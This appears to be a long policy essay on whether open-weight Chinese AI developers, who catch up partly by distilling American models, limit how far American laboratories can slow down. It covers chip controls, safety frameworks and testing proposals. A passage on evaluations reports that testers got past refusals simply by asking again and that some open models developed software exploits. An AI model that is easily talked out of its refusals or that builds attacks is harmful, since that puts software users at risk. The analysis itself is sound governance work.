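A laboratory with a closed model can sell only what it and its partners have the chips to run, whereas any company with suitable chips can sell a model whose weights are published. In late November, more than 40 hosts offered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter. They competed on price and saved money by storing the results of repeated requests, and buyers paid an average of about $0.0094 per million input tokens, as DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports. Customers used 59 trillion tokens of the model in the second week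 of November, which OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* puts at four times the volume of two months before, and 100 trillion two weeks later. Supply from this fringe is very elastic, and such elasticity limits a cartel's margin even when outsiders have a small share.

The hosts still need chips. From 16 November DeepSeek limited daily use by free users of its own service, which OhmyNews attributes to a shortage of chips and data centres. Most buyers also can't run the largest models, such as the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, on their own equipment. Some regulated companies won't use a Chinese service at all, though running the model on their own machines removes part of the objection. Some in Congress want to restrict Chinese models altogether.

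A more important limit is that a host can copy a model but can't produce the next one. To train a better model, a single organisation needs many advanced chips, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases since American officials tightened the rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. The same rules have left data centres in the region with spare capacity. The rules probably slow the development of new Chinese models more than the sale of existing ones, because a host outside China can still run a Chinese model it has already downloaded.

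Competition between hosts also makes it harder for developers to fund their next model. If 40 companies sell DeepSeek's model at little more than the cost of running it, little of the money reaches DeepSeek. The company has turned to investors instead, and OhmyNews puts the total at about 150 billion yuan in 2026, the largest part of it for its own data centre. The supply of today's open-weight models can grow within weeks, but developing better ones depends on investors, parent companies and governments willing to wait for a return.

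### Why the leaders' revenue kept growing

The leaders' revenue has grown quickly, which suggests that cheap models are not taking their best customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. When DeepSeek's R1 model caused a stock market panic in early 2025, one Axios writer suggested that it might be an "extinction-level event" for venture capital funds that had bet everything on the leading laboratories. He has since conceded that both OpenAI and Anthropic then increased their revenue massively. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as those two.

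The most convincing explanation comes from Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2. His *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) argues that open models make each task cheap some months after a closed model first manages it, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable. In February he thought the lag was holding steady at about six months and would most likely stay at six to nine. He was surprised it was so short, given how much more the leaders spend. On this view, the outsiders can grow rapidly and still never take the most profitable part of the market.

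Coding is a weak point for the theory. It is the one area where Lambert expects open models to stay close, because there is so much public code to learn from and a computer can check whether a program works. Anthropic also made its money from coding, and Cloutier and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind that revenue, which they say was not true of R1. Their judgement dates from August, though, and we can't predict from a few months of revenue figures how customers will behave once their contracts come up for renewal.

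The leaders may be under pressure even while their revenue grows. T-Mobile's larger rivals kept their market shares, perhaps because they had improved their terms, and a laboratory might likewise be growing while charging less than it would without outsiders. Cloutier and colleagues report that companies were giving subscribers extra usage, which looks like competition, though perhaps only among the leaders themselves. On the other hand, OpenAI could hardly have charged $5.00 for input that DeepSeek sold for $0.14 if most of its customers had considered the two equivalent. Price pressure appears severe for routine work and modest for the hardest tasks.

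### What it costs a leader to wait

A short lag also makes delay expensive, which matters more for pacing than the price of a token does. A laboratory can charge extra for a new model only until a cheap one matches it. If this premium is worth 10 a month and the lag is four months, the model earns a premium of 40. If the laboratory delays the release by six weeks and the open-weight rival still arrives on the original date, the premium falls to 25, a loss of more than a third.

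| Lag without a delay | Premium earned | Premium earned after a six-week delay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 4 months | 40 | 25 | 38% |
| 6 months | 60 | 45 | 25% |
| 9 months | 90 | 75 | 17% |

The loss is 15 in every row, but it matters far more to a laboratory that has to pay for an expensive training run out of three months of premium than to one with nine months. The calculation assumes that the outsiders' progress doesn't depend on what the leaders release. If the outsiders advance partly by distillation (training on the leaders' outputs), a delay would slow them too, and the loss would be smaller.

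### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Competitors can also weaken a laboratory's restraint through its own safety policy. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

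Open-weight developers could plausibly meet that condition. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on short hacking tasks, and the open models' safeguards hardly interfered with its tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers simply asked again. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3 helped develop exploits without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

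A laboratory might reasonably argue that withholding an ability achieves little, but only once anybody can download an outsider's model that has it. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so its release gave OpenAI no reason to relax the safeguards on its newest models. AISI regards the months before outsiders catch up as time for defenders to prepare, which they would lose if the leaders dropped their safeguards early.

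Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei's essay on pacing sets a similar limit, saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

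It would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had relied on this clause, because there would be no pause to observe. An adjustment by OpenAI should be easier to spot because the company has promised to announce one. In the best-known decisions of 2026, both companies slowed down instead. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, and Anthropic delayed its next model. A rival's release could still have influenced some less visible choice.

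For now, the open-weight developers probably matter less under Anthropic's clause than OpenAI and Google do. A company's lead is its distance from the nearest competitor, and Amodei has said that the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. How long Anthropic was willing to wait would depend on its lead over Moonshot or DeepSeek only if the American laboratories slowed down together.

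## Would outsiders keep advancing if the leaders slowed down?

Even if every American laboratory agreed to slow down, Amodei thinks they could give up only as much time as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Qian quotes his warning that if they give up more, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will overtake them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he worries that those projects would take fewer precautions against losing control of AI, and that even if control were not lost, China could use a lead to dominate democracies militarily.

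The limit allows only a short slowdown. Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if laboratories used it to make their models behave as intended, but most estimates put the American lead at well under a year. The limit also assumes that Chinese developers would advance at the same speed whatever the Americans did. But a developer that trains its models on the leaders' outputs may need the leaders to keep advancing, whereas a Texan oil company needs only OPEC's high price.

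### How long a lead lasts

How soon the followers catch up depends heavily on whether they slow down too. Suppose the leaders are 6.5 months ahead and halve their speed. If the followers continue at full speed, they gain half a month every month and catch up after 13 months. If they slow to three quarters of full speed, they gain only a quarter of a month every month and catch up after 26 months.

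Let L be the leaders' lead, measured in months of progress at normal speed, and let a and b be the speeds of the leaders and the followers, where 1 is normal. The followers catch up after L / (b − a) months. By then the leaders have postponed L(1 − a) / (b − a) months of progress, which gives them that much extra time for safety work.

| Followers' speed, with leaders at 50% | Months until they draw level | Months of progress the leaders can postpone |
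|---|---|---|
| 125% | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 13 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 26 | 13 |
| 60% | 65 | 32.5 |
| 50% | Never | No limit |

Amodei's limit is exact only if the followers' speed doesn't change, in which case the leaders can postpone as much progress as they are ahead. They can postpone more if the followers also slow down, and less if the followers speed up.

### What the followers owe to the leaders

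In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, considered what Chinese laboratories would do if American ones slowed down. It concluded that a slowdown would threaten the American lead less than many people think, because Chinese laboratories rely heavily on fast following, which means advancing by using what the leaders have already shown or released.

ChinaTalk starts from an estimate that Chinese models are currently 6–7 months behind American ones. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, and most other estimates are close to that average.

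To estimate how far behind the Chinese laboratories would be on their own, ChinaTalk uses figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think-tank in Washington. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how AI has improved with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates, partly from experiments that DeepSeek published, that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves about 6.5 months, which is close to the lag that Epoch AI observes. ChinaTalk adds the months saved by distillation to the present lag and estimates that the Chinese would be 13–14 months behind without fast following.

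Each step is uncertain. ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation useful but scarce, and suspects fast following as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. The value of computing power is debatable. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months.

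These figures describe a distance, but the illustration uses a speed. The two are consistent if copying always closes half the distance between the leaders and the point the followers would have reached alone. The followers then move at the average of the leaders' speed and the speed they could manage alone. If the leaders drop to half speed and the followers could manage full speed alone, the followers move at three-quarters speed and draw level after 26 months. By then, their own work has made up the entire 13 months.

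On these assumptions, the leaders could postpone 13 months of progress instead of 6.5, because the limit is how far the followers would lag without copying, which is more than the visible lead. But nobody knows whether copying closes the same share of a narrow gap as of a wide one.

### Restricted inputs and delayed releases

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down. In the first, the laboratories accept limits on what goes into their models, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the American lead considerably but probably not eliminate it.

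One reason is that each further step in AI requires several times more computing power than the last, so a laboratory that gives up a large share of its chips loses relatively little ground. By IFP's figures, each doubling of computing power corresponds to a little over three months of progress. If the Americans gave up half their computing power, their advantage would fall from 16 times to eight, and the followers' lag without copying would fall from 13 months to just under ten. If copying still halved that lag, the actual lead would shrink from 6.5 months to about five.

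The leaders would suffer that loss only once. If a rule also made their computing power grow more slowly than China's, their lead would shrink further every year, as in the half-speed illustration. A proposal to "limit compute" could therefore be tolerable or ruinous for the leaders, depending on whether it limits the level of computing power or its growth. ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like.

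In ChinaTalk's second scenario, laboratories build at full speed but test finished models for longer before releasing them. This isn't strictly pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the laboratories, but ChinaTalk thinks American regulation may be heading this way. If fast following gains Chinese laboratories about six months, and American laboratories hold their models back six months longer, the Chinese lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. The true gap would probably stay the same and might widen.

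The earlier assumption about copying gives a more cautious version of this. Suppose the leaders used to release models as soon as they finished them and now wait six months. The followers would be 13 months behind on their own, but the best model they can copy is six months old, so they end up halfway between, 9.5 months behind. The true lead has grown by three months, from 6.5 to 9.5. But anyone comparing the models on sale would find a lead of only 3.5 months, and might conclude that the delay was letting China catch up.

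The two approaches can be combined. ChinaTalk expects that either one would reduce the American laboratories' revenue, although the lost sales would not necessarily go to Chinese competitors.

### The channels of fast following

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind and can keep pace with much less effort. A slowdown would affect some forms of drafting more than others.

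Distillation is the best documented way for followers to build on the leaders' work. A developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the replies. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes how a developer can have the stronger model generate training exercises, write out its reasoning, clean existing data, or mark a weaker model's attempts. Copying skills this way is cheaper than developing them, which leaders usually have to do by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds.

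Anthropic gave the most detailed account of the practice in February 2026. As Toner (2026) summarised it in testimony to the American Senate, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the exchanges contained 150–400 billion tokens. DeepSeek had used only about 6.4 billion for the corresponding stage of training its R1 model. MiniMax seems to have followed the frontier closely, since it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

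It is harder to say how much the followers gained. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. But a gain on one test can overstate the general improvement. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses from several such cases that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. A much smaller model can't learn everything a larger one can do, and the follower still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

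A proper test of how much the copied data helped would require training the same Chinese model with and without it, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and coding, but that doesn't settle the question either. Those skills may be the easiest to copy, or developers may have concentrated on them because they sell.

In autumn 2026, American laboratories made their models harder to copy, which provided a rough test of whether Chinese developers could advance independently. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. Z.ai then missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter blamed the safeguards in part, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If the safeguards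 did contribute to the delay, that would suggest Chinese developers' progress depended partly on access to Claude.

This is still thin evidence. The source was anonymous, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and attributes it to changes in the model's design.

Followers also save resources by copying methods. Within months of OpenAI releasing its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories produced their own, sometimes with several times less computing power. Because they knew that the approach worked, they could stop spending on alternatives. Epoch AI doubts that this closes a tenfold gap in computing power, because a follower that understands a method at once may still need three months to train a model with it. American laboratories also learn from the designs that Chinese ones publish. Pacing would leave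 followers with fewer new results to imitate, but they could still use the old ones.

Training materials also get cheaper with time. American laboratories pay high prices for the newest specialised data and simulated tasks for training models, and suppliers often sell the same materials more widely and cheaply some months later. ChinaTalk gives a hypothetical example of two otherwise identical laboratories, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price. If the leaders bought less, suppliers might have less to resell.

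Theft and gossip don't depend on a product being on sale. A spy could take a model's weights, or a researcher could hear of a promising technique, before the laboratory released the model. Delaying releases would therefore prevent neither and could make theft more attractive, whereas limiting the research itself would leave less to steal.

Coding is the most important case. MiniMax, which focused on coding by AI agents, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories have copied most in coding and come closest to the Americans there. An American slowdown might therefore slow Chinese progress in one of the abilities that cause the most concern, because a model that codes well can help build its successor or attack other computers. But the effect might not last long, because a developer can check code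 by running it and so train its model further without a stronger one to copy.

### What the followers can do alone

How fast the followers could advance on their own depends largely on chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies rent many of these chips in foreign data centres. According to IFP estimates reported in the Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, this remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply, and smuggled chips provide another fifth.

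Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but a person familiar with its operations told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if the company loses all access to overseas computing. Kyle Chan says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that having less computing power mainly affects pretraining, and so delays the next generation of models. Having less data to copy mainly affects post-training, which refines a model's skills, so the effect shows up quickly in updates to existing models.

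China's own chips can't yet fill the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei's output amounts to 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing an advanced memory that AI chips need, but only a fifth of it is usable. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

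If a shortage of chips halved the followers' independent speed, they would never catch leaders who were also moving at half speed. However, the national figures may understate what a single Chinese project could do. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that the computing power concentrated in one project is what matters, and in 2025 it put Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. China could narrow that gap by pooling the chips it already has. An American slowdown might prompt it to try, although it would have to persuade fiercely competitive companies to cooperate.

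Chinese developers have plenty of talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many work in the United States. Of 100 such researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, according to research that Qian cites. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have fewer chips for experiments. Some researchers of Chinese origin might lose interest in an American laboratory that slowed down, though Qian doubts that any brain drain would matter before the slowdown ended.

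Chinese laboratories innovate as well as imitate. Brookings argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise innovations in Chinese papers. DeepSeek, for example, developed a widely noticed way of making models process long texts more efficiently. But AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* contends that Chinese laboratories mostly use such innovations to build products like those Americans have already shown to be worth building.

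Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly banned its AI laboratory from distilling outside models, partly because he said distillation could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would hardly let ByteDance get ahead. If others came to agree, a slowdown that left less to copy could push Chinese developers towards more original work. They would lose speed at first but might then become harder to hold back.

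### Why restraint works differently here than in a price cartel

When a cartel restricts its output, the price rises and outsiders produce more. In the earlier example of a small fringe, the outsiders sold 5 units at the competitive price of 20 and 12.5 at the cartel's price of 50. By contrast, if the leading AI laboratories hold back, outsiders may advance more slowly, because they use the leaders' models to help build their own. mtslive's *America First* also concludes that measures to pace American AI would probably slow open models elsewhere.

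The older effect would still operate, however. If the best American models improved more slowly, a cheap model that was nearly as good would become more attractive, and its developer would find it easier to raise money. American customers now readily buy the chips that China doesn't get, but if American laboratories needed fewer, outsiders could buy or rent more where export rules allowed. Followers would then have fewer advances to copy but more money and chips to develop their own, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

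The followers can also copy one another. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's abilities into its own model, others can distil them from that model. If the leaders slowed down, the followers' learning would therefore not drop all at once, because weaker developers could still catch up with the strongest one while it learned from American models it had not yet matched.

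### Does the steady lag prove dependence?

Chinese models have followed American ones for several years without falling far behind or overtaking them. America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* cites this steady lag as evidence of copying, because a gap of a few months is about the time it would take to distil a new American model and release the result. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese AI to a water-skier, who may at moments go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

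Epoch AI instead points to computing power, where the gap doesn't seem to have changed much. Two groups whose computing power grows at the same rate will stay about the same distance apart even if neither copies the other.

The two explanations predict the same lag while every developer advances as fast as it can, but different outcomes if the leaders slow down. Developers that rely on copying the leaders would slow down too, while those advancing on their own chips would keep going. IFP's estimate combines the two explanations, with the shortage of chips causing an underlying lag of 13 months and copying recovering about half of it. The lag has varied between four and 14 months, which is too irregular to show which explanation is right.

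### Disputed measures of the lead

The length of the lead is disputed, and every figure in the illustration scales with it. If followers kept going at full speed, a four-month lead would last 8 months instead of 13, and a ten-month lead would last 20. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a Stanford University study according to which almost no lead remains.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, shows how much the choice of test matters. On the day after its announcement in July, Kimi K3 was between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On Epoch AI's index, which takes account of how hard each test is, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Other comparisons use only hacking tests, as a British and American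 government assessment that CFR describes did, or separate public tests from private ones, as in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*.

| Comparison | Chinese lag in months |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index (scaling01) | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3, hacking (CFR) | About 6 |
| Several models, public tests (Hindustan Times) | 4–6 |
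| Several models, private tests (Hindustan Times) | 8–10 |
| Average over time, Epoch AI's index (Epoch AI) | 7 |

All of these estimates measure how long ago an American model first did as well as a Chinese one does now. For pacing, it matters more how long Chinese models will take to match today's American ones. From the trend on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. Moonshot's own trend gives a lag of about 8.6 months. Both projections assume that current trends continue, but a slowdown might change them.

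The followers' speed relative to the leaders is no more certain than their distance behind them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a calculation by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. By that measure the followers, most of them Chinese, are already improving faster. However, the trends that scaling01 fits to Epoch AI's index never cross. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its calculation shows that the followers and leaders may not be moving at the same speed when a slowdown begins.

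The American lead is larger than it looks because laboratories keep some models unreleased, as Anthropic did for a time with Mythos. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead for such models, apparently on top of its headline figures of 6–7 and 13–14 months, and cites evidence that Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. But only the laboratories can see this extra lead, so it is a poor basis for a public decision to slow down. If Chinese developers also began holding models back, people outside the laboratories could no longer tell how much of the lead remained.

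### If AI speeds up its own development

The illustration assumes constant speeds, but Amodei wants to slow down partly because AI has begun to accelerate AI research. If the leaders restrict this automation and the followers later reach it without restricting it, the followers could speed up. At 125% of their normal speed, they would catch up with leaders moving at half speed in under nine months, and the leaders would have postponed only 4.3 months of progress. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training.

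The same process could also help the Americans. Running AI researchers takes computing power, and the Americans have far more of it, so Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips compounds into better methods and then into a lasting lead. In May it thought that tighter controls on chips and copying might secure a lead of 12–24 months. But the advantage compounds only if the laboratories let AI accelerate their research. If they slowed down by restricting that use of AI, they would give up much of the advantage that was supposed to make slowing down safe.

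### How large a lead would be enough?

Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, argues that the obstacle is largely psychological. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, none had a clear answer. Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

How long a leader can delay depends on how much of its lead it insists on keeping. Amodei objects only to falling behind, so by his rule a lead of 6.5 months allows 6.5 months of delay. A government that also insists on staying at least six months ahead can allow only two weeks. If the lead grows to a year and the government raises its minimum to a year, it can't allow any delay. David Sacks, who said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (quoted by 80,000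 Hours), appears to regard the entire current lead as indispensable.

Qian thinks the minimum keeps rising because people add other Chinese strengths to the comparison. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. She thinks people who expect China to win tend to mistake its plans for achievements and a few returning researchers for a trend. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

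Her evidence is mostly anecdotal, and some people in Washington may have a number in mind that they would rather not reveal. Wanting a margin is also reasonable when estimates of the lead range from about one to ten months. But uncertainty can justify only a limited margin, and a government can't tell when it has enough if it never states how much it needs.

Bauschard suggests judging a Chinese lead more concretely, by whether it would let China do something specific that American defences couldn't counter, such as disabling weapons through a cyberattack, and by how long that advantage would last. A short lead in hacking might meet this standard even if a lead of several months on a general index didn't. He warns that a very large American lead could also be dangerous, because Beijing might act against Taiwan or American AI companies before the advantage became permanent.

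## How could restraint survive developers who do not join?

Cartels have tolerated outsiders, admitted them, fought them, and asked governments to act against them. AI laboratories that wanted to slow down could likewise exempt weaker developers, bring capable ones under common safety tests, restrict the chips and model outputs that outsiders need, or ask for a law that binds everyone.

### Leaving weaker developers alone

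If Chinese developers do not join, American laboratories can slow down by no more than their lead over them. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei accepts this limit and says that American laboratories are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead. thezvi thinks the real lead is larger, especially when judged by whether China could push the frontier forward by itself.

Domestic safety laws can exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the most capable models, apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. But revenue is a poor measure of danger when some developers give their models away. A start-up could fall below the threshold even if it published a model as capable as one that earns a closed laboratory billions.

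A threshold based on capability would fit better, but legislators would have to decide whether to keep it fixed. Suppose a rule covers every model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. A developer four months behind the leaders would come under it four months after they did. If the rule instead covered only the best models at any given time, the same developer would never come under it, and could release a model with that ability untested four months after the leaders had to test theirs. A regulator could compromise by raising the threshold as defences improved, for example once software companies had repaired the flaws that such a model exploits.

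Laboratories can also tolerate outsiders more easily if the restraint is narrow. In August 2026 IFP proposed limiting only the kinds of automated AI research that pass a danger threshold. Laboratories would move the freed researchers and computing power to safety work, or to deploying existing abilities more widely. A laboratory that used its idle chips to serve customers could keep some revenue it would otherwise lose to outsiders, though the outsiders would still be catching up in capability.

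This approach is hard to use against competitors because it mainly restricts the leaders. It could still discourage growth. A start-up approaching $500 million in revenue would have a reason to sell to a larger company that already complies, and the industry might lose a maverick.

### Why nobody can recall a released model

An open-weight developer that discovers its model is dangerous can't switch it off, as a closed laboratory could, because everyone who downloaded the weights has a complete working copy. Even the companies that defended open weights in a July letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

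Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous ability its tests missed, and that this ability would do 100 units of harm a month. If a closed laboratory notices the ability and withdraws the model after one month, the expected harm is 1 unit. If the model is open-weight and people keep using it for two years, the expected harm is 24 units. To match the closed laboratory, the open-weight developer would have to reduce the chance of a missed danger to about 0.04%. The real difference is probably smaller, because defenders would adapt, and it would disappear if thieves stole the closed model's weights.

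After a model is released, a government can still forbid American companies to host it, make users liable for damage, or fine the developer to discourage the next release. But it can't reach copies on private machines or in other countries, so a rule meant to stop a dangerous ability from spreading has to apply before publication.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, illustrates the difficulty. It would require large developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in an emergency. thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that an open-weight model can't have a kill switch, and that the bill effectively exempts open-weight models because it covers only models that a company hosts. If Congress later removed the exemption, developers of open-weight models would have no way to comply.

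### Testing every capable model

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Before a model's release, testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model doesn't behave as intended. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He wrote that the tests should show whether open models are riskier. A month earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he had also called for tests of whether models could automate AI research.

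Tests burden an outsider much less than a slowdown does, because a developer can keep working at full speed and keep giving away any models that pass. This makes it easier to bring in companies that would never accept a limit on pace, but it also means that tests alone might not slow anyone down. They take time and money before each release, and a developer whose model failed would lose much more.

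An American testing rule would apply to American open-weight developers and any foreign company that wanted American customers. It couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing an untested model in China. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective.

In July the White House was consulting the leading laboratories on draft standards for new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It was also considering an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves under government supervision. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to establish a testing framework. The draft standards were to be voluntary, at least in name, and thezvi doubts that tests will have much force unless somebody explains what happens when a model fails one.

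Industry input is useful because the laboratories know their models best, but it also gives them a chance to write tests that their competitors can't pass. For example, if a regulator required safeguards that users can't remove, no open-weight model would be likely to pass. That rule might be sensible for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but applied to ordinary coding it would be a way to shut out competitors.

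### What China might agree to

Amodei thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks, because they threaten China too. This fits Barrett's finding that agreements keep many members when they require little more than each member would do alone. A joint limit on the pace of AI development would require members to do much more than that.

The United States and China have begun to talk. In his second essay Amodei welcomed steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and IFP wants the American government to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability. But neither country has a reliable way to check what the other is doing. The work is still at an early stage, since IFP's recommendations include building prototypes, test sites for hardware, and a single data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. IFP also wants intelligence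 agencies to find ways to monitor Chinese computing without China's help.

Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem inside American companies, but it is hard to imagine either government giving the other's inspectors the same access to its best laboratory that an employee has. Even if both did, they could write rules that suited their own companies and leave a French developer like Mistral to choose between obeying and losing both markets.

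### Limiting chips and copying

Export controls are meant to slow Chinese developers whether or not they join an agreement. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Measures against distillation limit what Chinese developers can copy from other developers' models. Anthropic and IFP recommend combining the two.

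Chip controls and a block on copying extend a slowdown in different ways. The earlier estimate was that Chinese developers would be 13 months behind without copying, and that copying halves the gap. The table shows how many months of progress the leaders could postpone before the followers caught up, and how many if they had to stay six months ahead. It assumes that the leaders drop to half speed, that chip controls slow the followers' own work to three quarters of its normal speed, and that any block on copying has been in place long enough to take full effect.

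| | Lead at the start | Months postponed before drawing level | Months postponed while staying six months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying continues | 6.5 | 13 | 1 |
| Copying blocked | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| Copying continues, chip controls | 6.5 | 26 | 2 |
| Copying blocked, chip controls | 13 | 26 | 14 |

Blocking copying keeps the lead wider until the followers catch up, which matters to a government that insists on a margin. It doesn't delay when they catch up, because they ultimately close the gap through their own work. Chip controls slow that work and so double the available time in either case.

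American policy on chips has been less consistent than this suggests. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. In early December, the House's Republican speaker and Democratic leader both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One candidate for inclusion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them.

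Chip controls apply to Chinese developers whether or not they publish their weights, but they don't affect American or European outsiders or any model already released. The controls also reduce American chipmakers' sales, give China more reason to build its own chips, and may make China less willing to negotiate. Amodei wants to maintain the controls while pursuing cooperation, much as the Bombay shipping conference cut its rates against the Strick Line while considering what to offer it.

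The leading laboratories have also cooperated directly against distillation. By April 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to share information about attempts to copy their models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. They shared it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Sharing makes sense because a distiller blocked by one laboratory can query another's models.

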